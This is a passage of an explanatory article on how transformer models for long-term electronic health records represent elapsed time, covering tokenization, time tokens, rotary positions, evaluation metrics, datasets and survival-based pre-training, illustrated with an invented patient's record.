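# Language models for long-term patient records: how they represent time and how reliable they stay

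## What a long-term patient record contains and how a language model reads it

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record that a hospital or clinic keeps on each patient. It holds diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, procedures and staff notes, each with one or more dates, and can cover decades for someone with a chronic illness. Since about 2019, researchers have trained transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, on millions of these records. Some of these models estimate the risk of a disease or generate possible futures for a patient. Others summarise the record and answer a doctor's questions about it. All of them need a way to handle time, because the same two diagnoses can mean different things if they are a week apart or ten years apart.

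### Coded events and free text

Much of the record is structured data, stored as a list of codes. *A multimodal generative model for structured and unstructured electronic health records* includes demographics, diagnoses, procedures, vital signs, laboratory results and medications in this category. The codes come from standard lists such as ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, in which E11.9 stands for type 2 diabetes without complications. The rest of the record is written notes, which hold much that has no code, such as why a doctor stopped a drug or what the patient remembers of an illness long ago.

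*Transformer models in biomedicine* describes the coded part of a patient's record as an irregular time series. The record grows only when the patient comes in and someone writes something down, so sick people tend to have denser records than healthy ones, and a long gap between entries is hard to interpret.

The record of an invented patient, Joan Pruitt, illustrates the problem. It begins when she is 58, and its main entries over six years are listed below. HbA1c measures average blood sugar over roughly the past three months, and 6.5% or more is in the diabetic range. The eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, and a value below 60 is low.

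| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2019 | Blood test: HbA1c 7.9% |
| 18 March 2019 | Diagnosis: type 2 diabetes |
| 18 March 2019 | Prescription: metformin |
| 10 September 2019 | Blood test: HbA1c 6.8% |
| 22 November 2021 | Clinic note: "mild heart attack a couple of years ago, treated at another hospital" |
| 6 December 2021 | Blood test: eGFR 54 |
| 14 March 2023 | Hospital admission: heart failure |
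| 11 March 2025 | Blood test: HbA1c 8.4% |

The first test and the diagnosis are two weeks apart. After September 2019, the record has no entries for 26 months. Joan may have been well, stayed away during the pandemic, or seen doctors whose records never reached this clinic. The heart attack suggests the last of these. It happened at another hospital, so this record has no code or test results for it, and its only date is "a couple of years ago". Counting back two years from November 2021 gives late 2019, but people use the phrase loosely, and the heart attack could even have come before the diabetes diagnosis.

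The dates in the table are also less reliable than they look, because a record mixes several kinds of date. The nurse drew Joan's first blood sample on 4 March, but the laboratory released the result on 6 March. After her 2023 admission, Joan went home on 19 March and a hospital coder assigned the heart failure code on 27 March, but the database filed that code under the day of admission, 14 March. Anyone reading the table later would assume that her doctors had the diagnosis that day. The availability time, when a piece of information could first be seen, matters a great deal when researchers test a model on old records.

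Repeated codes and text also make the record harder to interpret. The clinic enters Joan's diabetes code again at nearly every visit, largely for billing, so a count that treated each entry as a new diagnosis would count one disease many times (the table lists only the first entry). The doctor writing up the March 2025 visit pastes in the sentence from 2021 unchanged. "A couple of years ago" now seems to mean 2023, the year of the heart failure admission, and the record appears to contain a second heart attack that never happened.

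### Tokens, attention and next-token prediction

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In ordinary text, a token is a word or a piece of one. In a coded record, it can be a diagnosis, a drug or a test result. Because a vocabulary cannot hold every possible number, developers often sort results into bins, such as tenths of the range of values seen in training. If Joan's readings of 7.9% and 8.4% fall in the same bin, the model cannot tell them apart. *Representation Before Training* (2026) notes more generally that no later step can recover information lost in tokenization. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) found that combining an event's code and value in one token gave better predictions, with less computing, than splitting them across several.

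Each token then becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training, and attention mixes these lists together. From every embedding the model computes three further lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the key of each token j, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

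Here d is the length of the lists. The token's new representation is the average of all the values v, using these weights. After many rounds, the token for Joan's heart failure can carry information from a diabetes code four years earlier, even with hundreds of entries in between. But the formula has no term for elapsed time, so a gap of four years has the same effect as a gap of four days unless the developers build elapsed time into the tokens, the embeddings or the weights.

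Next-token prediction is the usual way to train such a network. Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025), in *Clinical insights*, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product of steps, each of which depends on everything before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The training program then applies a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was heart failure and the model gave it a probability of 2%, the penalty is 3.9. At 20% it would have been 1.6. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across millions of histories.

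### Event models and general language models

Two kinds of model use this machinery on patient records. An event model is a transformer that developers train from scratch on sequences of coded medical events. A general language model is trained mainly on ordinary text and receives the record as text. An event model that takes only codes as input has no trace of Joan's heart attack, because her record has no code for it. A general language model can read the sentence in the note and use any medical knowledge it learned in training, but it has to work out when things happened from written dates and loose phrases. The two kinds overlap somewhat, since some systems turn notes into codes first and others train on clinical text.

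The early event models borrowed their design from BERT, a 2018 Google language model that learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Li and Rao (2019), in *BEHRT*, applied the method to nearly 1.6 million people and predicted the onset of 301 conditions. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks true cases above others, was 8.0 to 10.8 percentage points higher than for earlier deep networks. The records came mainly from British general practice, through a database that *Transformers in Healthcare* (2023) identifies as the Clinical Practice Research Datalink. BEHRT rests on an analogy that *Deep Bayesian Gaussian processes for uncertainty estimation in electronic health records* describes, in which diagnoses and medications are words, a visit is a sentence, and the whole history is a document. The analogy is useful but leaves out the time between visits,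 which has no equivalent between sentences. The journal version of *BEHRT* lists four main challenges, including the irregular intervals between visits and the way a disease early in life can affect events much later.

Med-BERT followed BEHRT and used hospital data from 20 million patients. It kept about 82,000 separate diagnosis codes, whereas BEHRT grouped its codes into 301 categories, according to *Comparing natural language processing representations of coded disease sequences for prediction*. Med-BERT also had a second training task, predicting unusually long hospital stays. *CORE-BEHRT* (2024) reports that many later models built on BEHRT and Med-BERT.

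Stanford's CLMBR (short for clinical language model-based representations) instead learned by predicting which codes come next. It was designed so that one model could be trained on all patients and its summary of a patient's history reused for many separate predictions. Stanford later released a model of this type trained on 2.57 million patients. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* tested it on data from a children's hospital in Toronto and from an American intensive-care database. After some adaptation, it matched gradient boosting, a strong conventional method, trained on all the local data. Where only a few labelled examples were available, it did 13% better. That is probably the best practical argument for event models, since most hospitals have few labelled cases of any particular outcome.

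Developers then began to use next-token prediction to generate patients' future health events. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) cites two early examples: Event Stream GPT, a software library for training such models on events in continuous time, and Foresight, which models patient timelines. Delphi-2M, a newer model trained on data from 0.4 million British volunteers, predicts rates for more than 1,000 diseases and can generate health histories up to 20 years long. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) report in *Medical world models in healthcare* that Delphi-2M's developers tested it on data from 1.9 million Danes without changing its parameters.

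### How researchers score a prediction

Suppose two models predict who will enter hospital with heart failure within a year, and five patients later turn out as follows.

| Patient | Admitted? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | No | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | Yes | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | No | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | No | 10% | 5% |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Pairing each of the two admitted patients with each of the three others gives six pairs. Model A ranks all of them correctly except patient 3 against patient 2, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Model B ranks the patients in the same order, so it has the same AUROC.

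But Model B's probabilities are half the size of Model A's, so the two models differ in calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the events occur. Model A's probabilities add up to two expected admissions, which matches the two that occurred, while Model B's add up to one. A real check would need far more patients and would compare predicted and actual rates at each level of risk, because a model can be right on average while overstating high risks and understating low ones.

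The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one figure. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Model A scores (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.01 + 0.01) ÷ 5 = 0.156, and Model B scores 0.219. Predicting 40% for all five patients would score 0.24. None of these figures measures how well a model predicts when in the year an admission will come.

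### The main datasets

Research in this field relies on a few datasets. MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) covers about 40,000 critical-care patients at an American hospital, and MIMIC-IV is its larger and more recent successor. Both are open to researchers who sign up for access, which explains much of their popularity. However, they provide limited support for claims about long-term records because most intensive care stays last only days. To protect privacy, their curators also shift each patient's dates by a random amount, which preserves the intervals between events but hides the exact calendar year. The 2023 review *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* examined 84 models for medical records and found that most had learned either from small, narrow clinical datasets such as MIMIC-III or from public biomedical text. It concluded that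 the usual tests gave little indication of how useful the models would be to a health system.

EHRSHOT, a Stanford dataset, covers fewer than 7,000 patients but follows them over years and across departments. UK Biobank links the health records of about half a million volunteers, who joined in middle age or later and are generally healthier than the British population.

Epic Cosmos is much larger. It pools de-identified records from health systems that use software from Epic, the largest American vendor of record software. Epic's *About Cosmos* lists 304 million patients and 20.4 billion encounters. Cosmos links inpatient and outpatient charts even when patients move between health systems, which would help with a case like Joan's if the other hospital also contributes. Only people at participating organisations can access it.

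### What is in use in late 2026

Epic's own event model, Curiosity, was trained on Cosmos and generates possible future timelines for a patient. In February 2026, Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity* (2026) announced that the Cosmos research community could begin to work with the model. It is not yet used in routine care. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), Epic said at its August meeting that 20 healthcare organisations were working to validate Curiosity and that Epic planned to release it in its record software in March 2027. Epic also promises a case-by-case evaluation before any workflow depends on the model.

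Tools that turn the chart into prose are much further along. More than 300 organisations use the summaries that Epic's assistant Art writes for clinicians. In Epic's survey, 68% of users said that summaries drawing on notes from other institutions had shown them information they would otherwise have missed. This is an encouraging sign that the summaries help clinicians learn about care received elsewhere, but errors that nobody noticed would not appear in a user survey.

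On 1 September 2026 OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a link between Epic charts and ChatGPT for Healthcare, with UCSF Health as a pilot partner. The first question it suggests to clinicians is what has changed since the patient's last visit. Epic said the link runs on freely available interfaces, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). Physicians who rated the system for OpenAI across 27 uses, including clinical timelines, judged 99.1% of responses safe. The lowest figure, 97.9%, was for reviewing medication history and safety. Safety ratings are a fairly limited measure of whether the system gets dates right, since an answer can put an event in the wrong year and still do no obvious harm. The connection is read-only for now, and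 OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* tells clinicians to check the source record and the relevant dates before they rely on a response.

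## How elapsed time is given to the model

Attention does not account for elapsed time unless developers build it in. The simplest option is to give the model only the order of events, and other options rarely perform much better.

### Order alone

The first event gets position 1, the second gets position 2, and so on. In Joan's record, the diabetes diagnosis and the metformin prescription come from the same visit and are one position apart. Her kidney test and her heart failure admission are also one position apart, even though they were 15 months apart.

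Foresight inserts a new age token whenever the patient has had a birthday. Pang, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *CEHR-XGPT* that two events a day apart then look the same as two events 90 days apart if no birthday falls between them.

The order of events alone can indicate how much time has passed. Several blood gas results in a row imply that only hours passed between them, because doctors rarely request them that often outside intensive care, and a second yearly eye check implies that about a year has passed since the first. A model trained on millions of histories can learn many such patterns without receiving any dates.

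### Time tokens

Renc, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer*, made the gaps between events explicit in ETHOS, an event model trained on MIMIC-IV. Their program sorts a patient's events by date, inserts a token for the interval between consecutive events, and deletes the exact times. ETHOS has 13 of these time tokens. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* adopts the scheme and lists the bins: 5–15 minutes, 15 minutes to 1 hour, 1–2 hours, 2–6 hours, 6–12 hours, 12–24 hours, 1–3 days, 3–7 days, 1–2 weeks, 2 weeks to 1 month, 1–3 months, 3–6 months, and 6 months. Events less than five minutes apart get no token between them. Long gaps get several six-month tokens in a row, so 1.4 years becomes three tokens and 1.76 years becomes four.

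Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, adapted the method for Curiosity, which their paper calls Comet. Curiosity also has 13 time tokens, though its shortest covers one to five minutes. It rounds any gap over six months to the nearest whole number of six-month tokens. With that rule and the bins above, Joan's coded record becomes:

HbA1c 7.9% → [2 weeks–1 month] → type 2 diabetes → metformin → [3–6 months] → HbA1c 6.8% → [6 months] × 4 → eGFR 54 → [6 months] × 3 → heart failure → [6 months] × 4 → HbA1c 8.4%

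The sequence has 13 time tokens for 7 events. This ratio is unusually high because Joan's record is sparse. Her first gap is exactly 14 days, the boundary between two bins, so a difference of a few hours could change the token.

Suppose Joan had gone into hospital 14 months after her kidney test. Fourteen divided by six is 2.3, so the gap would round down to two six-month tokens, or 12 months. Her actual gap of 463 days, a little over 15 months, rounds up to three tokens, or 18 months. A difference of about five weeks has become a difference of six months. Every gap from 9 to 15 months gets the same two tokens, and nothing later in the network can separate them. This affects any question with a cut-off date. A program that adds up the tokens would place the 14-month admission at 12 months, on the edge of a one-year prediction window, although it happened two months after the window closed.

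Rounding can lengthen or shorten a gap, so the errors partly cancel over a long history. Joan's 11 six-month tokens add up to 66 months, which happens to be almost exactly right, even though two of the three gaps are each off by nearly three months. The tokens for shorter gaps are no more precise in proportion to the gap's length. The longest gap covered by the 3–6 month token is twice the shortest, and for the 1–3 month token it is three times the shortest.

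ETHOS treats "1–3 days" and "3–7 days" as separate vocabulary entries, like two diagnoses, and nothing in its set-up marks the first as shorter. When Renc and colleagues plotted the learned embeddings, however, the time tokens lay in order of duration, with the two shortest close together and the two longest close together. The model had learned this order from how the tokens occur in records. ETHOS also gets the patient's age and the starting year of the record, both in five-year steps, although MIMIC's shifted dates make the starting year nearly useless.

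CEHR-XGPT, an event model that Pang and colleagues trained on about 2.6 million patients from Columbia University's hospital, uses finer tokens, with a separate one for each number of days up to about three years. Joan's longest coded gap, 818 days, would be the single token D818. All gaps over 1,080 days share one "long-term" token, whether they last four years or fourteen. Daily tokens preserve patterns that bins hide, such as the large number of follow-up visits at exactly 7 or 14 days. But many daily tokens are rare, and D818 may occur only a few times in training. The developers therefore added a task in which the model splits each interval into years, months and days. D396, for example, is one year, one month and one day. This lets the model apply what it learns from common intervals to rare ones.

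### Time added to the embedding

A time token takes up a place in the sequence. Developers can avoid this by turning the time into a list of numbers and adding it to the embedding of the event itself. BEHRT does this with the patient's age. Zhang and Li (2025), in *ChronoFormer*, use two such additions:

E(t, Δt) = E₁(t) + E₂(Δt)

Here t is the time of the event and Δt is the time since the previous one. E₁ uses sine waves, which can represent daily and other cycles, and the model learns E₂ during training. When Zhang and Li removed both, the AUROC for predicting death in MIMIC-IV fell from 0.879 to 0.863. Removing either of the model's other two new features, its two-level attention and its selective masking of important events, lowered it by about 0.025. So time helped, but less than either of the other features, and a test on hospital stays offers little evidence about gaps of years between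 events.

Developers also have to decide what to measure time from. *A deep learning model to dynamically predict cancer-associated thromboembolism* describes a transformer that predicts blood clots in cancer patients. For each event, the model receives the time since the last observation, the treatment date and the cancer diagnosis, along with the patient's age. It can therefore represent the same abnormal blood count differently depending on whether it occurs shortly after treatment or a year later.

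Delphi-2M represents time as the patient's age. According to *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, its input is a series of pairs, each containing a diagnosis and the age at which the patient first had it. Young people can go many years without a new diagnosis while their underlying risk changes a good deal. To fill these gaps, the developers add "no event" tokens to each history at random, on average one every five years.

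### Rotary positions computed on age

Rotary position embeddings, which Jianlin Su and colleagues developed for ordinary text, put position into the comparison between query and key. The computer takes the numbers in each list two at a time and treats each pair as a point on a plane. It then rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. A rotation by the angle φ works like this:

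R(φ)(x, y) = (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ)

In a text model the position is the word's place in the sequence. The SickKids team in Toronto, whose experiment appears below, used the patient's age in days instead. Let aᵢ be Joan's age at the event that the model is updating and aⱼ her age at an earlier event. For one pair of numbers from the query q and the key k, with a rotation speed of θ per day, the match is

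R(θaᵢ)q · R(θaⱼ)k = q · R(θ(aⱼ − aᵢ))k

The two sides are equal because turning two points by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged. Turning both back by θaᵢ returns q to where it started and leaves k rotated by the difference. Writing Δ for aᵢ − aⱼ, the days between the two events, and multiplying out gives

(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) cos(θΔ) + (q₁k₂ − q₂k₁) sin(θΔ)

This term depends on the ages only through the gap between them. The full attention score sums these terms over all the pairs, each with its own speed.

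To encode Joan's record this way, suppose that she was born on 10 January 1961.

| Entry | Position (age in days) | Days since previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c 7.9% | 21,237 | – |
| Type 2 diabetes | 21,251 | 14 |
| Metformin | 21,251 | 0 |
| HbA1c 6.8% | 21,427 | 176 |
| eGFR 54 | 22,245 | 818 |
| Heart failure | 22,708 | 463 |
| HbA1c 8.4% | 23,436 | 728 |

The sequence has seven tokens instead of 20, and every gap is exact to the day. If q and k are both (1, 0), the match is cos(θΔ). At a speed of 0.001 radians per day, the heart failure token has a match of 0.89 with the kidney test 463 days earlier and 0.11 with the diabetes diagnosis 1,457 days earlier, but neighbouring days are almost identical. A pair that turns at 0.1 radians per day separates neighbouring days easily, but it completes a full turn every 63 days, so it cannot distinguish a gap of one week from a gap of ten weeks.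 The model therefore needs both fast and slow pairs. Because a cosine rises again after it falls, the match does not automatically weaken as events get older.

This method has limits too. If time is counted in whole days, the diagnosis and the prescription share a position, as would all of an intensive-care patient's events on the same calendar day. Developers can use fractions of a day to separate them. The formula also cancels out the ages, so if a prediction depends on whether Joan is 28 or 58, the model has to get her age from another source.

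### Attention weights that depend on the gap

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Aware Attention for Enhanced Electronic Health Records Modeling*, gave attention a direct measure of elapsed time. Their model, TALE-EHR, multiplies each match by a learned function of the gap t before it computes the attention weights:

score = (q · k / √d) × w(t), where w(t) = σ(a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + … + a₅t⁵)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the model learns the coefficients a₀ to a₅. Suppose a recent event and an old one both match the query with a score of 3. Without w, they get equal attention. If w is 0.9 for the recent event and 0.2 for the old one, the scores become 2.7 and 0.6, and the recent event gets 89% of the attention.

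An event with w near zero still keeps a moderate share of the attention, because its score goes to zero and the exponential of zero is one. An old event with a strongly negative score would even gain attention. So w makes the model less selective about distant events, which is a slightly odd way to represent forgetting.

The learned curves still look medically sensible. As the gap grows, w falls quickly for acute kidney injury but slowly for type 2 diabetes and heart failure, so older events keep more of their influence in those two conditions.

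Yu and colleagues also tested two simpler versions on nine disease predictions in MIMIC-IV. Removing the time function lowered AUROC by between 0.017 and 0.039. Replacing the smooth curve with seven fixed intervals lowered it by between 0.008 and 0.022, so the intervals kept somewhat under half of the benefit on average. For heart failure, AUROC was 0.938 with the curve, 0.921 with the intervals and 0.902 with neither. These effects are large for this literature, but they may overstate the value of exact timing. The version without time is meant to rely on the order of events, but it may have had little access to order either, because the attention formula has no other term for position.

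### Laboratory values in bins

ETHOS, Curiosity and the SickKids models all sort each test's results into ten bins that hold equal numbers of results. For Curiosity, Waxler and colleagues did this for the 1,000 most common numeric tests, separately for each unit of measurement. These bins work for tests on very different scales, but they lose detail at the extremes. The top bin contains the highest tenth of all results, so it can include both a mildly raised potassium and a life-threatening one. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that binning both time and laboratory values hides small changes that some predictions may need.

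ETHOS and Curiosity encode each test result as two tokens, one for the test and one for the bin its value falls in, and use the same ten bin tokens for every test. In ETHOS, the learned embeddings of the bin tokens are again in the right order. The middle bins are closer together than the top two, which fits the medical view that a change near the average usually matters less than a change among very high values.

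The SickKids group has since built a model without bins. *PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) rescales each result so that 0 is the lower limit of the laboratory's normal range and 1 is the upper limit. A small network then uses that number to scale and shift the embedding of the test's name. If the normal range for HbA1c is 4.0% to 5.6%, Joan's 7.9% becomes 2.4 and her 8.4% becomes 2.75, so the model can distinguish them. But the program caps values at 3, which corresponds to an HbA1c of 8.8%. Readings of 9% and 12% would still get the same value, although the difference matters in diabetes.

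PORTER's average AUROC across 74 tasks only matched that of a fixed-vocabulary model with the same core network. Exact values brought no visible gain on those tasks, although the two models also represented the events themselves differently. PORTER's clearer advantage was its ability to handle unfamiliar codes at another hospital.

### The SickKids experiment

Most of the evidence so far comes from developers who removed one part of their own model. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* reports a more controlled comparison at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, known as SickKids. The researchers varied three choices, with two options for each, and trained a separate model on all eight combinations:

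- **Time:** rotary positions on age in days, or the 13 time tokens with ordinary positions.
- **Events:** a code and its value joined in one token, or split across several.
- **Workflow:** a laboratory test as one result, or as an order, a sample collection and a result, each with its own time.

All eight models had the same core of 115.6 million parameters and learned by next-token prediction from the records of about two million patients, which contained 169 million events. The researchers froze each model and took its numerical summary of the patient at midnight on the day of admission (for readmission, at midnight on the day before discharge). They fitted a logistic regression to these summaries for each of 74 prediction tasks, including transfusions, scans, drugs, abnormal laboratory results, long stays and death. The table gives the average AUROC.

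| Events | Workflow stages | Rotary positions on age | Time tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | No | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Split | Yes | 0.881 | 0.874 |
| Joined | No | 0.882 | 0.876 |
| Joined | Yes | 0.886 | 0.880 |

Rotary positions did better on 71 of the 74 tasks, raising AUROC by 0.007 on average (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.008), and needed 9.6% less computation in training because the sequences were shorter. Joined events did better on 73 tasks, by 0.008, with 39.5% less computation. Workflow stages helped on 64 tasks, by 0.007, but required 35.6% more computation. These improvements in AUROC are consistent but small. A gain of 0.007 means that the model ranks seven more pairs of patients correctly out of every thousand.

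In a follow-up test, joined and split events performed equally well when the researchers removed all values and left only codes. Adding values improved the joined version by 0.009 but did not improve the split version. The joined version kept its advantage when both versions received the same number of past events, so a shorter history does not explain the gap. The split version seems to do worse because "bin 9" means high blood sugar after one code and poor kidney function after another, and the model has to learn each combination from limited data.

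Another follow-up compared the ways of encoding time with order alone, using joined events throughout. Rotary positions raised AUROC by 0.003 (0.001 to 0.004). Adding the patient's age and its square as extra numbers at every layer, on top of the rotary positions, gave the same 0.003 gain over order alone. Time tokens lowered AUROC by 0.003 (0.002 to 0.005). The paper's explanation is that time tokens break up the sequence and use space without adding enough information. The network's design may have made this worse. In most layers, each token could attend only to the 128 tokens around it, so every time token in that window displaced a medical event.

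Those results are weaker evidence about long-term records than the number of tasks suggests. At least half of the patients in the training data had timelines of a day or less. Nearly all the predictions were about the rest of a hospital stay that had just begun, and for these it probably matters little whether a past gap lasted 9 months or 15. A model given only the order of events might do much worse at predicting, for example, kidney failure over ten years.

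The advantage of rotary positions over time tokens also failed to carry over to another hospital. When the researchers applied the frozen models to adults in MIMIC-IV, rotary positions were ahead by only 0.002 (interval −0.001 to 0.005), which is compatible with no effect. Workflow stages made no difference either. The advantage of joined events stayed at 0.008 across 13 tasks, even though nearly 70% of the adult events had no matching token. The paper suggests that positions based on children's ages become unreliable for adults. But the ages cancel in the rotary formula, so the problem would have to come from gaps between events that are longer than any in the training data. Adult histories could contain such gaps, especially if each one includes an entry dated at birth, but this is a guess.

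In models that the team trained from scratch on MIMIC-IV, rotary positions scored 0.842 and time tokens 0.836 with joined events. With split events, the scores were 0.839 and 0.836. The advantage is therefore not limited to children. It seems that the model has to learn how to handle elapsed time from the records of patients like those it will later assess.

### The case for time tokens

Pang and colleagues view time tokens more favourably, comparing them with adding time to the embedding. They start with two events, each of which either happens (1) or does not (0). The right answer is "yes" if the events' dates are at most seven days apart and exactly one event happens, or if the dates are further apart and both happen. If the model adds each event's value to its date, a first event of 0 on day 0 and a second event of 1 on day 6 give the inputs 0 and 7. The same first event with a second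 event of 0 on day 7 gives the same inputs. The correct answer is "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second, but no network can tell them apart from these inputs. A separate token for the gap keeps the inputs different.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so exact collisions of this kind are rare, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore ran a simulation with a harder set of rules, in which the answer depended on the gap in five different ways. They trained two tiny transformers on 1,000 examples for 20,000 steps. The one with a time token quickly reached perfect accuracy, while the one with summed embeddings improved slowly and had not reached it by the end of training.

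The simulation provides some evidence for time tokens, but its design rather favors them. The researchers measured accuracy on the training examples. They also gave the time-token model the gap directly, while the other model had to calculate it from two dates. Some of the other model's difficulty may have come from the subtraction rather than the summing.

The other evidence comes from CEHR-BERT, the group's earlier model, which had both time tokens and time embeddings. Its performance dropped sharply without the tokens and much less without the embeddings, which suggests that the tokens contributed more in that model. This isn't a clean test of summing, though, because Yu and colleagues describe CEHR-BERT as placing the time numbers alongside the event's embedding instead of adding them to it. The comparison model in the CEHR-XGPT paper doesn't resolve the question either, because it keeps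 the time tokens and drops only the extra training tasks attached to them.

These findings are compatible with the SickKids results, since time tokens could easily perform better than summed embeddings but worse than rotary positions. The SickKids study compared time tokens with rotary positions and with order alone, while Pang and colleagues compared them with summed embeddings. Neither study tested both rotary positions and summed embeddings. The tokens also differ, since SickKids used 13 coarse bins and CEHR-XGPT has more than a thousand daily tokens.

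SickKids used its models to summarise a past in which every date was known, but a model that generates a future has to produce the dates as well. *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation* describes how ETHOS generates one token after another until a chosen event appears or the simulation reaches a time limit. To estimate the chance of readmission within 30 days, the program adds up the generated time tokens and stops when the total passes 30 days. A model that receives time only through rotary positions has no time tokens to add up. It can predict that Joan's next event is a heart failure admission, but it cannot give that event a position without her age at that admission.

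The SickKids paper did not test generation, but it argues that its findings probably hold for other uses because tokenization comes before everything else. That is plausible for joined events but less convincing for time, because a model without time tokens cannot write down an interval unless developers add a separate output for it. Delphi-2M has such an output and produces an age with each new diagnosis. How precise the intervals must be depends on the use. Pang and colleagues note that forecasts can tolerate some compression of the timeline, whereas artificial patient records for research need realistic intervals throughout, including the length of each hospital stay.

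## Training a model to predict what happens next and when

Next-token prediction is still the usual way to start training an event model. *How Deep is the Signal?* (2026), for example, describes a model that looks for signs of colorectal cancer in primary-care records. In pre-training, the model predicted the next entry from a vocabulary of 18,733 tokens and estimated the time until that entry, though the time estimate had a weight of only 0.1 in the loss. During training, the average next-token loss fell from 9.84 to 3.78, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 44 equally likely entries.

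### What a model can learn from the next entry

Most entries in a medical record are routine. The dataset prepared for *SurvivEHR* (Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) contains about 7.6 billion events from English general practices, of which only 51 million (0.7%) are diagnoses. The rest are prescriptions and tests. A plain next-token loss gives every entry the same weight, so a model can do well mostly by learning which prescription follows which.

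Repeated codes make the problem worse. Once Joan's diabetes code has appeared, it is a safe guess for nearly every later visit. Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* that a model can score well overall by repeating old diagnoses and still be bad at predicting new ones. Their model, RAVEN, predicts all the codes of the next visit at once. During training, a chronic condition counts for less the more often it has already appeared in the patient's record.

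Gao and colleagues tested RAVEN on first diagnoses of seven diseases, excluding any diagnosis within a year of the prediction. At a two-year horizon, its average AUROC was 0.780, against 0.626 to 0.662 for three next-token models. Some of the gap may come from simulation rather than training, because those three models had to estimate each risk by simulating 64 futures per patient, while RAVEN needed a single calculation.

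### Patients whose follow-up ends

Next-token training also wastes information about people who stay well. Joan's record ends in March 2025, six years after her diabetes diagnosis, and contains no stroke. She might have one in 2027 or never. This is called censoring. Follow-up ends before the event occurs, so researchers know only that the time to the event is longer than the time they observed. A next-token loss applies only where there is a next token, so a period without events at the end of a record has no effect on the model.

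Suppose a clinic follows three patients. One has a stroke after two years, and the other two leave after four years without one. That is one stroke in ten total years of observation, or 0.1 per year. Dropping the two censored patients would leave one stroke in two years, a rate five times too high.

Survival analysis handles this with the hazard, the rate at which an event occurs at a given moment among people who have not yet had it. With a constant hazard λ, the chance of remaining free of the event for t years is e^(−λt). The likelihood for one patient is

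L = λ^δ × e^(−λt)

where δ is 1 if the event happened at time t and 0 if follow-up ended then. The training penalty is −ln L, or λt − δ ln λ. For the three patients it adds up to 10λ − ln λ, which is smallest at λ = 0.1, the rate found by counting.

The formula assumes that the end of follow-up is unrelated to the patient's risk, which is doubtful for medical records. For example, someone who changes doctors when moving into a nursing home is probably frailer than patients who keep the same doctor.

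### MOTOR: a separate clock for each code

*MOTOR* (Steinberg, Fries and colleagues, 2023) pre-trains a transformer with this likelihood. After every event in a patient's history, the model estimates the time until the next occurrence of each of 8,192 codes. A repeat prescription next week and a heart attack in three years are separate targets, so the model still learns to predict the heart attack even though the prescription comes first.

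MOTOR divides the future into periods and keeps each hazard constant within a period. If Joan's hazard of stroke is 0.01 per year in the first year and 0.03 in the next two, her chance of avoiding a stroke for three years is e^(−(0.01 + 0.06)), or 93.2%. With eight periods the model needs more than 65,000 hazards after every event. To keep this manageable, it computes each one from two shorter lists of numbers:

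ln λ(code k, period p) = M(p) · β(k)

M(p) describes the patient's state in that period, and β(k) describes the code. The list β(k) stays the same across periods because Steinberg and colleagues expect a disease's risk factors to remain mostly constant.

They then compared this objective with next-code prediction on records from an academic medical centre, using a version of AUROC that allows for censoring. They had removed the codes for the six test diseases from pre-training.

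| Disease | Next code | Time to event |
|---|---|---|
| Coeliac disease | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Heart attack | 0.862 | 0.887 |
| Lupus | 0.842 | 0.863 |
| Fatty liver disease | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.860 | 0.865 |
| Stroke | 0.857 | 0.875 |

The gains were statistically significant for four of the six. They are larger than most of the gains from better encodings of time, but the test is less long-term than it sounds, because half of the recorded events for every disease came within 11 months of the prediction. The researchers also kept only about four patients without the disease for each patient with it, which raises the hazards. As they argue, this shouldn't change the ranking of the methods, but a risk of 20% in this sample would be much lower in an ordinary clinic.

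### When one event can come before another

Now suppose that a patient could develop two diseases, with constant hazards of 0.02 and 0.03 per year. The hazard of getting either one is 0.05, so the chance of at least one within five years is

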